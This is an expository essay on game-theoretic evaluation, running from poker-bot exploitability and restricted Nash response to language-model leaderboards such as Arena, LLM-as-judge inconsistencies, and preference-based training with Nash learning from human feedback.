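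The same measurements suggest that the true payoffs may not be the best ones to train on, even when the only goal is low exploitability. Programs of this period solved a simplified version of poker, which grouped similar hands together, and then played the solution in the real game. For Polaris, a program that played human professionals in 2008, the Alberta team also solved versions with altered payoffs, including one that gave the winner of each hand 7% extra. In real poker, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 227, compared with 235 for the one trained on the true payoffs. The researchers suggest that the bonus masks some of the errors that the simplification introduces. They also found that solving the simplified game more precisely eventually made a strategy *more* exploitable in the real one.

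In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em after more than 900 processor-years of computation. That September, Waugh (2015) wrote in *Call for Participlation* that the competition's steering committee felt the limit events had stagnated.

### Champions that lose more than a player who folds

No-limit hold'em was too large for an exact calculation of a program's exploitability, so *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced an exploiter called local best response. It needs access to the program's strategy, which it uses after each action to update the probability of each of the program's 1,326 possible private hands. It then picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. As with any exploiter, its winnings are only a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

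Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 runoff. They lost these amounts, in milliblinds per hand:

| What the exploiter could do | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 522 | 407 |
| Also bet the pot or all its chips, in the last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, in all four rounds | 763 | 2,429 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 |

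Two older versions of Hyperborean did even worse. Folding every hand loses at most 750, which is at most a quarter of what any of these programs can lose, so always folding ranks above them all by the worst-case standard. But it would come last, or nearly last, under either of the competition's rules, since even the worst program in the 2017 event lost only about 570.

Competition results barely reflected these weaknesses, because the matches among the top three in 2016 were all decided by less than 24 milliblinds per hand. Act1 was harder to exploit than Slumbot but lost to it in the competition. Baby Tartanian8 wasn't tested. Brown and Sandholm had cut its strategy from 16 terabytes to fit a 200-gigabyte limit, mainly by making it take one fixed action in each situation after the first betting round. Lisý and Bowling expected this to make it highly exploitable, but it won the competition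 under both rules.

These bounds can be very loose. Slumbot appears about five times less exploitable when the exploiter may use 56 bet sizes from the start, although extra options could never hurt a true best response. The exploiter is greedy and puts its money in too early. In another test, it lost 536 milliblinds per hand to a program that a full best response with the same bet sizes could beat by 90. Slumbot and Act1 could therefore be ranked in the wrong order, but the comparison with folding still holds because true exploitability can't be lower than these bounds.

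Lisý and Bowling thought a good approximation to equilibrium would need a substantially different approach. Later programs have done better, and *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes two of them, DeepStack and Libratus, as having low exploitability.

### Equally safe, but not equally profitable

Even if the approximation were perfect, a game can have many equilibrium strategies. They all give the same guarantee, but they can earn different amounts from an opponent who makes mistakes.

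Kuhn poker is small enough to show this by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and either may bet one more chip. Murgoci and colleagues list the first player's equilibrium strategies, which depend on a number α between 0 and 1/3. The first player bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α, and always passes at first with a queen. If the first player passes and the opponent bets, the first player folds a jack, calls with a king, and calls with a queen with probability 1/3 + α. Each of these strategies guarantees an average of at least −1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the best the first player can guarantee.

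Against an opponent who never bets and always folds to a bet, a player with a jack loses one chip at showdown by passing but wins one by bluffing. Bluffing therefore gains two chips over passing. Whatever α is, a queen breaks even on average and a king always wins one chip. The king's win offsets the jack's loss from passing, and the player holds a jack a third of the time, so the player averages 2α/3 chips per hand.

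A different opponent plays perfectly except that it always bets a queen after a pass. The player can exploit this by passing with a king and then calling, which wins one extra chip. The player holds a king against a queen in one deal out of six and passes the king with probability 1 − 3α, so the player's average result is −1/18 + (1 − 3α)/6.

| First player's strategy | Against the folder | Against the queen-bettor |
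|---|---|---|
| α = 0: never bets first | 0 | 0.111 |
| α = 1/3: bluffs a third of jacks, bets every king | 0.222 | −0.056 |

These two rows are equally good by the minimax standard. A player who expects to meet folders should choose the second, and one who expects queen-bettors should choose the first. When both players use equilibrium strategies, it doesn't matter which ones they use, but against any other opponent the best choice again depends on the population, even for a player who refuses to take any risk.

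### Paying for profit with risk

A player who accepts some risk can earn more. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Throwing each option a third of the time earns an average of 0 whatever the opponent does. Always throwing paper earns an average of 0.25 per game, but loses 1 per game if the opponent switches to always throwing scissors.

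The obvious compromise is to throw paper with weight w and play the equilibrium otherwise. This earns 0.25w and risks losing w. It is a poor bargain, however, because it makes the player throw less rock, and rock is the protection against scissors. It is better to leave rock at one third and move weight from scissors to paper:

| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Earns against the model | Worst-case loss |
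|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 1 |

The second row is the simple compromise with w = 1/3. The third row earns twice as much for the same risk, which is the most any strategy can earn at that risk. Earning the first two thirds of the possible profit requires a risk of 0.333, and earning the last third adds another 0.667.

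The second row is clearly a mistake, but the rules of the game don't determine which of the other three to play.

### Restricted Nash response

In 2007, Johanson and colleagues introduced restricted Nash response, a way to find these best trade-offs in games as large as poker. It starts from a model of the opponent, which might come from records of earlier games, and a number p between 0 and 1. The researchers then solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything. The player never learns which case applies.

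In a symmetric game, the solution is the strategy that maximises

p × (winnings against the model) − (1 − p) × (exploitability)

Johanson and colleagues prove that for any p above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model than the resulting strategy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, that strategy is the even mixture when p is below 2/3, one third rock and two thirds paper when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when p is above 8/9. Lanctot and colleagues ranked rock-paper-scissors programs by return minus exploitability, weighting the two equally. This corresponds to p = 1/2, where the best strategy is the even mixture, which doesn't exploit this opponent.

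The rules of poker don't determine p, which one can read as trust in the model. Johanson and colleagues imagine facing a new version of a familiar program and setting p to 0.75 because they expect it to play 75% of hands as before. In their experiments, they instead adjusted p until the exploitability in a simplified version of the game was about 100 millibets per hand. (A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet and equals a milliblind in limit hold'em.)

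They tested the method on seven limit hold'em programs of varying quality. A60, a failed experiment, was by far the weakest. These are the results of three strategies against A60, and against all seven programs plus CFR5, which is itself a near-equilibrium strategy:

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average over all eight | Worst of the eight results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
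| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| CFR5 | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The best response to A60 beats it by a wide margin but loses to every other opponent. Other best responses have the same weakness. One trained on a program called PsOpti4 beats it by 137 and loses to all the others. The restricted response to A60 wins about a quarter as much from A60, but it has the highest average of the three and never loses by more than 45.

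That average depends on A60. Without it, the restricted response averages about 7 and CFR5 about 51. The restricted response would beat CFR5 in a bankroll contest among these opponents but would probably lose to it in a runoff, because A60 would be eliminated early. Restricted responses to the better programs were less specialised. The one trained on S1239 averaged 59 against the eight opponents and lost only to CFR5, by 20.

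A player rarely knows which opponent it is facing. Johanson and colleagues therefore gave an adaptive player four counter-strategies and let it learn during a 1,000-hand match which one earned the most. Against BluffBot and Monash, two competition programs it had no model of, the version using restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, while the version using plain best responses did badly.

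Adapting to opponents helps only if they have weaknesses worth finding. The Alberta team entered the 2012 limit bankroll event with a program that built new strategies during play. It came fourth, and the team acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum that in many cases its ordinary approximate equilibrium would have done better, probably because many of the other entries were also near equilibrium. Slumbot, the program closest to equilibrium, won both limit divisions that year.

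### AlphaExploitem

In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) says an agent's goal is to earn the highest total reward against the opponents it actually encounters, and he points out that equilibrium play does not use data about them. But he also says opponent modelling has had quite limited success so far in games with hidden information.

AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues presented in May 2026, is a recent attempt to do better. It extends an earlier program, AlphaHoldem, with a transformer that reads the record of all previous hands against the current opponent. During training it faces three pools of opponents:

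- a league of its strongest past versions, ranked by Elo;
- a set of hand-written weak players, such as a "maniac" that nearly always raises and a "folder" that nearly always folds;
- a wider store of its own past versions, including weak ones.

The league is there to keep the agent sound, and the other two pools give it mistakes to exploit. Murgoci and colleagues then tested it on Kuhn poker and Leduc, against the hand-written players from training and against others it had never met. The figures are in big blinds per hand:

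| Game and opponents | With the record of past hands | With the record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

A version trained only against the league earned about 0.5 in Leduc and 0.03 in Kuhn against the players from training. About half of AlphaExploitem's winnings in Leduc therefore come from adapting to the opponent, and it can also adapt to unfamiliar opponents. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to recognise types of weak play instead of memorising particular players.

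There is less evidence that AlphaExploitem stays safe. Murgoci and colleagues report that it nearly breaks even against an equilibrium player, and describe this as exploiting weak play without losing performance. But an equilibrium player doesn't look for mistakes to exploit. A best response to AlphaExploitem itself would be a much harder test, especially an opponent that plays badly on purpose for 50 hands and then punishes the adjustment. Almost all the hand-written players follow one fixed strategy. The only exception in the Kuhn test switches between maniac and folder every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem does.

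Both games are also tiny, and Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that writing a good set of weak players for full Texas hold'em may be harder. Language models are a possible alternative, but the paper cites 2026 results in which they struggled to match dedicated poker programs, particularly against equilibrium play.

Even with the opponents fixed, the measured progress depended on how the researchers averaged the results. Against the new Kuhn players, AlphaExploitem's average winnings hardly changed during training. When the researchers divided its winnings from each player by the most that anyone could win from that player, the average rose steadily. Some of these players make only small mistakes, so winning the maximum from them adds little to an average in chips. Under a bankroll rule, that would count as almost no progress, although the agent had learned to exploit them far more fully.

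## Language-model leaderboards: rankings that depend on prompts and rivals

Language models compete on whatever prompts people choose, whereas poker players compete with cards from a shuffled deck, which favours nobody. On Arena, a website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

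Each vote is zero-sum between the two models, but a model's score depends on which prompts users submit and which rival models AI companies enter.

### From votes to scores

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Writing πᵢ as 10^(rᵢ/400) turns this into the Elo formula. Elo ratings normally change after every game, whereas Arena fits all the votes at once. Both methods give each model a single number, so the scores can't represent a cycle.

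The mix of prompts can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of coding prompts but only 40% of writing prompts. A wins more comparisons overall if more than a third of the prompts are about coding, and B wins more if less than a third are.

Prompts can also create a cycle, even if every type of prompt ranks the models clearly:

| Prompt type | Best | Second | Third |
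|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Maths | B | C | A |
| Writing | C | A | B |

Model A beats B on coding and writing, B beats C on coding and maths, and C beats A on maths and writing. If the three types of prompt are equally common, A wins two thirds of the votes against B, as does B against C and C against A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in the 18th century. If coding prompts rise to 60% and the other types fall to 20% each, the cycle disappears and A beats both B and C.

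### What happens when developers chase the rating

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who try to top such a leaderboard. Each model m is a list of numbers that give its ability in each skill. Each prompt p is a list of shares, adding up to 1, that give how much it tests each skill. Model i's advantage over model j on that prompt is

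p · (mᵢ − mⱼ)

which is the difference in each skill, weighted by how much the prompt tests it.

The simulation starts with random prompts and models. In each round, it adds random improvements to candidate models until one gets the top rating, then adds that model to the leaderboard. The prompts stay the same in one version, while in the other, each round also adds whichever of 64 random prompts separates the models most. The prompts in Arena-Hard, a fixed test made from difficult Arena prompts, were selected in much the same way.

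Over 32 trials, Liu and colleagues tracked how evenly the models' abilities were spread across the skills. When developers maximised Elo, abilities became steadily less evenly spread, as models specialised in whichever skills the initial prompts tested most. Adding new prompts made the specialisation worse. When developers instead maximised a rating based on a game-theoretic equilibrium, abilities stayed well spread.

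Let p̄ be the average prompt and m̄ the average rival. A model's expected advantage is p̄ · (mᵢ − m̄), and its gradient, the direction of fastest improvement, is p̄ itself. If the average prompt is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), one unit of improvement in the first skill adds 0.40 to the model's expected advantage, while one unit in the third adds 0.25. A developer with one unit of improvement to allocate gains most by putting all of it into the first skill, even though the average prompt weights that skill only slightly more than the second.

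The rivals appear only in the subtracted term, so they don't affect the direction. For any fixed mix of prompts, this game is transitive in the strict sense that Balduzzi and colleagues used, so the models cannot form a cycle. The specialisation comes entirely from the prompts. Once the models differ most in the first skill, prompts about that skill separate them best, so new prompts reinforce the specialisation.

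The simulation probably exaggerates the effect because it has no diminishing returns, whereas a real developer usually finds the tenth improvement in coding harder than the first improvement in a neglected area. The simulation is better evidence for the direction of the incentive than for its size.

Real prompts do repeat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 197,000 single-turn conversations between Arena users and models from the company Cohere. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the data by 20% on average, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. In an older public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* but none mentioned Chaucer.

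Singh and colleagues also trained one small model in three ways, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

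Arena replied that the experiment is not evidence about its own leaderboard, because Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. That is a fair reason to doubt that the gain would be as large on the leaderboard, but a model that does better on Arena's hard prompts would probably gain some votes from Arena's users too. The MMLU scores are weak evidence of harm, since they barely changed and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well a model converses. But the experiment shows that the win rate on this kind of prompt can double without any gain in general knowledge.

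### Letting an opponent choose the tasks

Nash averaging can keep duplicates from affecting ratings. Earlier sections applied it to agents that play each other, but it also works for agents and tasks. One player picks an agent and the other picks a task. The first player gains the agent's score on that task, and the second loses the same amount. *Deviation Ratings* explains that an agent's rating is its average score across the tasks, using their equilibrium weights.

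Take three agents and two tasks:

| Agent | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 45 |

The equilibrium gives coding a weight of 0.4 and writing a weight of 0.6. A then scores 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56, B also scores 56, and C scores 51. If the task player chose coding more often, A would score above 56, and if it chose writing more often, B would.

Now suppose someone adds a second copy of the writing test:

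| Agent | Average of two tests | Average of three tests | Nash average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 53.3 | 56 |
| B | 55 | 56.7 | 56 |
| C | 52.5 | 50 | 51 |

The plain average now puts B ahead of A, just as adding a second scissors put rock ahead of paper. Nash averaging splits the 0.6 between the two copies, so no rating changes. *Deviation Ratings* says this clone invariance lets organisers include all their data without removing duplicates, and prevents anyone from raising a model's rating by repeatedly submitting the same prompt that favours it.

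But the writing test may have appeared twice because people write twice as often as they code. In that case Nash averaging discarded useful information, and someone choosing a model for an office would want the plain average. A defender of Nash averaging could reply that an organiser who wants to weight tasks by use should measure use directly, since the number of copies in a test set is a poor measure of it. On Arena, though, how often people ask something does measure use, at least by Arena's own users.

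A second difficulty is that the task player looks for weaknesses even on unimportant tasks. Suppose we add an anagram test on which A scores 20, B scores 30 and C scores 50. The equilibrium now gives weights of 4/7 to writing, 3/7 to anagrams and zero to coding. B and C tie for first with 47.1, and A drops to 31.4 even though it is the best coder by 20 points. If anagrams made up 1% of real use, and coding and writing shared the rest equally, an average weighted by use would still put A first with 59.6, ahead of B with 54.8 and C with 52.5.

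*Deviation Ratings* calls this way of comparing models and tasks unsatisfying because the hardest tasks determine every model's rating. In the extreme case, a task on which every model scores 0 gets all the weight, and all the models tie.

### Prompt, king and rebel

Liu and colleagues avoid that extreme case by giving the player who picks the prompts a different goal. In their three-player game, a "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and a prompt player picks a prompt. The king scores between −1 and 1, depending on how clearly a judge prefers its model's answer. The prompt player scores the size of that preference, whichever model it favours, so it looks for prompts that separate the two models. An impossible prompt scores zero because it doesn't separate them.

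The rebel earns the opposite of the king's payoff, except that it loses 1 if it picks the same model as the king. Without this rule, both could settle on the same model, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt to another. A model's rating is what the king would gain on average by switching to it from its equilibrium strategy, so the best models score 0 and the others score below 0.

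With a third player, the game loses the two main conveniences of two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium is now hard to compute in the worst case, and if players choose their strategies from different equilibria, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues compare the second problem to driving, where everyone can keep left or everyone can keep right, but it doesn't work if some keep left and others keep right.

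In their own data, from a game with 17 language models and the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, they found 80 equilibria in which no player randomises. These come from five prompts, on each of which one model beats all the others by the full margin. That model can be king whichever of the other 16 the rebel picks, because the king and the prompt player already earn the maximum and the rebel loses 1 whatever it does. The king is Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of the prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another two, and the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash on the fifth, a request for a small Python function. A rating that wrongly used one of these equilibria would therefore depend on a single prompt.

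Nash averaging picks the most evenly spread equilibrium, but in more general games that rule is no longer clone invariant. Liu and colleagues show this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

- If both swerve, both score 0.
- If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other wins 1.
- If neither swerves, both lose 12.

In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each swerves with probability 11/12. The third is the most evenly spread, so the rule picks it. If the game gains a second copy of "straight", a driver who always goes straight can split that choice evenly between the copies. The first two equilibria then count as more evenly spread than the third, and the rule switches to one of them.

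To prevent this, Liu and colleagues measure evenness in a way that counts identical options as one. They start the players at the most even mixture by that measure, then gradually make them less random and follow the equilibrium as it changes. In their data, this led to the safest of the 128 randomised equilibria they compared, meaning the one in which players do best if the others aim for a different equilibrium.

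Liu and colleagues tested the method by adding copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply after 250 extra prompts, but its equilibrium rank stayed first even after 500. The guarantee doesn't cover slightly altered copies, but the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually when as many as 1,000 of them were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so they warn that its first place may reflect a preference for its own answers. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods, because both used the same judgements.

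The objection about marginal tasks still applies. Liu and colleagues report that the small subset of prompts that separates the strongest models heavily influences the ratings. These prompts are informative, but they aren't necessarily important to users.

### Rating without choosing an equilibrium

*Deviation Ratings* takes a different approach, using coarse correlated equilibria. A mediator announces a probability distribution over combinations of choices, one choice for each player, and then draws a combination. Before the draw, each player can agree to follow the mediator or switch to one fixed choice. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by switching. A linear program can find one for any number of players.

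A strategy's deviation rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is never above 0. The calculation goes in rounds:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain from switching as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that reach this limit.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating.

The ratings depend only on the gains, so they are unique even if several distributions give the same gains. Copying a strategy doesn't change the ratings, and a model that does at least as well as another in every situation rates at least as high.

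The paper applies this to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, again with a third player who picks tasks that separate the models. Averages and Elo gave nearly identical ratings. Under deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared first place. Claude did well at tasks such as generating code, Gemini at tasks such as summarising, and GPT-4o at tasks such as Connections, a word puzzle.

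The paper presents the tie as a fair summary of models with different strengths. That may be true for a researcher, but the tie is less useful to a buyer, because this method can give a word puzzle as much influence as programming, and few people choose a language model for its skill at word puzzles.

It is less clear whether the extra machinery leads to better models. *Deviation Ratings* reports a simulation that started with eight random strategies and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Only deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium in a general-sum game, but rating by plain average also did so in a zero-sum game.

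### Treating prompts as voters

The 2023 paper *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* instead treats each task or prompt as a voter that ranks the models, and combines the rankings with a voting rule. In the example with anagrams, C beats A on writing and anagrams, and beats B on coding and anagrams. With one vote per task, C therefore defeats each rival two votes to one, although it is best at only one task.

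But rankings discard the margin of each win, as *Deviation Ratings* points out. A beats C by 20 points on coding and C beats A by 5 on writing, yet each result counts as one vote. Votes can also form a cycle, as in the table of coding, maths and writing, and the voting rule then has to break it.

Some voting rules are unaffected by copies of a candidate, so a company can't gain by entering the same model twice. But these rules still count repeated votes, which on a leaderboard are repeated prompts. Liu and colleagues consider this insufficient for open leaderboards, where anyone can submit a prompt many times, but acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes would go against the spirit of voting theory. An election counts identical ballots separately because they come from different people. Whether a leaderboard should count repeated prompts separately depends on whether they come from many people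 or from one person using a script.

### Which models a company shows

AI companies influence their scores through the models they enter. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta was testing 27 private models on Arena, according to Singh and colleagues. Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. Companies could see the score of every version and did not have to publish them all.

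The best of several scores tends to be high partly because of luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, by a wide margin, and a gap of 17 points is about what chance would produce. But a company exploits this chance variation when it keeps only its best score. With a typical error of 11 points, as in this test, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

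The two sides disagree about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulation's arbitrary assumption about the spread of scores determined the result. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades to nothing as new votes come in. This seems about right for luck alone. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the typical error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score roughly 14 points too high.

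The other reason is that the versions really differ, and this advantage doesn't fade. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models scored between them, although even these intervals overlap slightly. Arena considers this selection good because it helps companies find their best models. But a company that selects this way finds the model that Arena's users like best on Arena's prompts. Liu and colleagues simulated the incentive to do this.

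They also disagree about who has access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies and found no academic laboratory using it. Arena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can test as many versions as capacity allows. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

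Arena also decides how often each model appears in battles and when to retire it. Singh and colleagues found that a model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while one from the startup Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. The researchers also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired.

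Retiring a model can change how the others rank. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D in 90% of battles on one kind of task but only 20% on another, and users gradually shift from mostly the first kind to the second. If the organisers retire D halfway through, the data include D's early losses but not the wins it would have had later, so B ranks too high and D too low. Hamilton and colleagues proved something similar about match schedules in general, but in this simulation the prompts change as well as the opponents.

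### When a language model is the judge

Human votes take time to collect, so many developers use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, compares every model with one fixed baseline and ranks the models by how often they win. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept the same place between any two rankings.

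The models did not form any cycles overall, as long as the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, but their margins were inconsistent. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Strong chess players also have a clear order with inconsistent gaps between them.

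Some of the changes in rank may be noise, because models of nearly equal strength swap places easily. Cycles were more common on individual prompts, which Xu and colleagues tested with four groups of three models. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers, its preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of the prompts, most often when the three models were similar. When the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judged them, the figure was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. On more than 96% of the prompts, the order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons.

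GPT-4-Turbo's preferences sometimes formed cycles even when the order of the answers made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. Asking it to reason before answering reduced its bias towards answers in one position but produced more cycles. Both judges are now several generations old, and the gap between them suggests newer ones would do better.

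Xu and colleagues recommend making every model play every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, after a correction for judges that prefer long answers. The gain is modest, and measuring it this way assumes that Arena's ranking is correct. To save computation, they also propose matching a new model only with rivals close to its estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the new model would need about 5 opponents instead of 19.

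### How Arena computes its scores in late 2026

Arena still uses the Bradley-Terry model, with several additions. *Arena-Rank*, which announced the code's public release when the company was called LMArena, describes an extension for "style control". It adds terms to the formula for features of an answer's appearance, such as length, so that a model doesn't rise just because users like long answers. This is a decision about what "better" means, since users did vote for those answers.

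The code also reweights the data to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's policy, states that the scores remain unbiased as a result, however often each model appears. An earlier version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), adds that new and leading models may appear more often than others. Reweighting reasonably addresses the complaint about unequal sampling, but it can't supply prompts that users never send. If the models don't fit on a single scale, their scores also still depend on which rivals are present.

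Prompts can vary a lot even within one website. Arena began turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two random models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from these battles have counted since 12 May 2026. These votes come from longer and harder conversations, with more coding, so a model's score could shift without any change to the model. Arena found that these users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so it added a term to the formula to correct for each bias.

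Companies can still test several private versions. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if the model was tested privately before release. Arena removes the label once enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck, but companies still benefit from choosing the version that Arena's users prefer.

Arena now gives each model a rank and a range of possible ranks. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own. In a sample ranking that LMArena published with its code, Grok 4 came third with an interval from 1078 to 1108. Judging by the ten models listed, its true rank could be anywhere from second to eighth. The range reflects uncertainty about the votes,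 but not about whether the prompts were the right ones.

Readers can partly choose which prompts a ranking covers, because Arena publishes separate rankings for coding, for eight groups of occupations and for "expert" prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. Since June 2026 it has also ranked models on longer tasks by what happens during them, such as how often the user has to correct the model. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena introduced another method, which replaces new votes with the judgements of reward models, programs trained on past votes to predict which answer people will prefer.

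## Training language models on preferences: what an answer must beat

Developers also use comparisons like Arena's votes to train language models. Since 2023, several research groups have recast this training as a two-player zero-sum game so that the objective still makes sense when people's preferences form a cycle.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

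1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y).
3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model they started with.

A policy here is a rule that gives every possible answer a probability, so a language model is a policy.

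The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as Arena does, but rates answers instead of models. The probability that y beats y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If 75% of raters prefer one answer to another, its score should be higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

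Now suppose that three equal groups of raters rank three answers like this:

| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each rater is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. As with rock, paper and scissors, no scores can reproduce this cycle. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

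In practice one answer will score slightly higher by luck, and a language model that fully maximises the reward will always give that answer. A small change in the mix of raters has the same effect. If group 1 makes up 34% of raters and the others 33% each, A gets the top score and the model always answers A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, observes that using only one person's comparisons would avoid the problem but waste everyone else's.

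### The score depends on which answers people compared

A further problem with reward models is that their scores depend on which policy produced the answers for comparison, unless the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted scores match each answer's average win rate against that policy.

In the three-group example, suppose the policy writes A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. C then has the best average because it beats the most common answer. The fitted scores give C a 58% chance of beating B, although B beats C two to one. If the policy had mostly written B, A would have had the best average. The ranking depends on how often each answer appears, as in the second scissors example. This is closely related to Hamilton and colleagues' result that Elo ratings depend on the match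 schedule.

Munos and colleagues therefore replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers and estimates how likely a random person is to prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this estimate doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers. They acknowledge that with limited data it still does, because the model will be less accurate on kinds of answers that are rare in its training data. But as the policy changes, developers can keep the preference model and add to it, whereas they would have to refit a reward model.

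### Nash learning from human feedback

In the game that Munos and colleagues propose, two policies answer the same prompt and each tries to write the answer that people prefer. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that an answer from policy π beats one from policy π′, averaged over prompts. The goal is

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The game is symmetric and its value is one half, so by the minimax theorem there is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three equal groups, that policy gives A, B and C each a third of the time. If the groups change to 34%, 33% and 33%, the mixture only shifts to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C.

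Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has a reference policy μ, a penalty strength τ and a step size η. Each round works as follows:

1. Blend the current policy π with the reference policy, making the probability of each answer y proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find how often y beats an answer drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply y's probability in the blend by e^(η × that win rate).
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result is the next policy.

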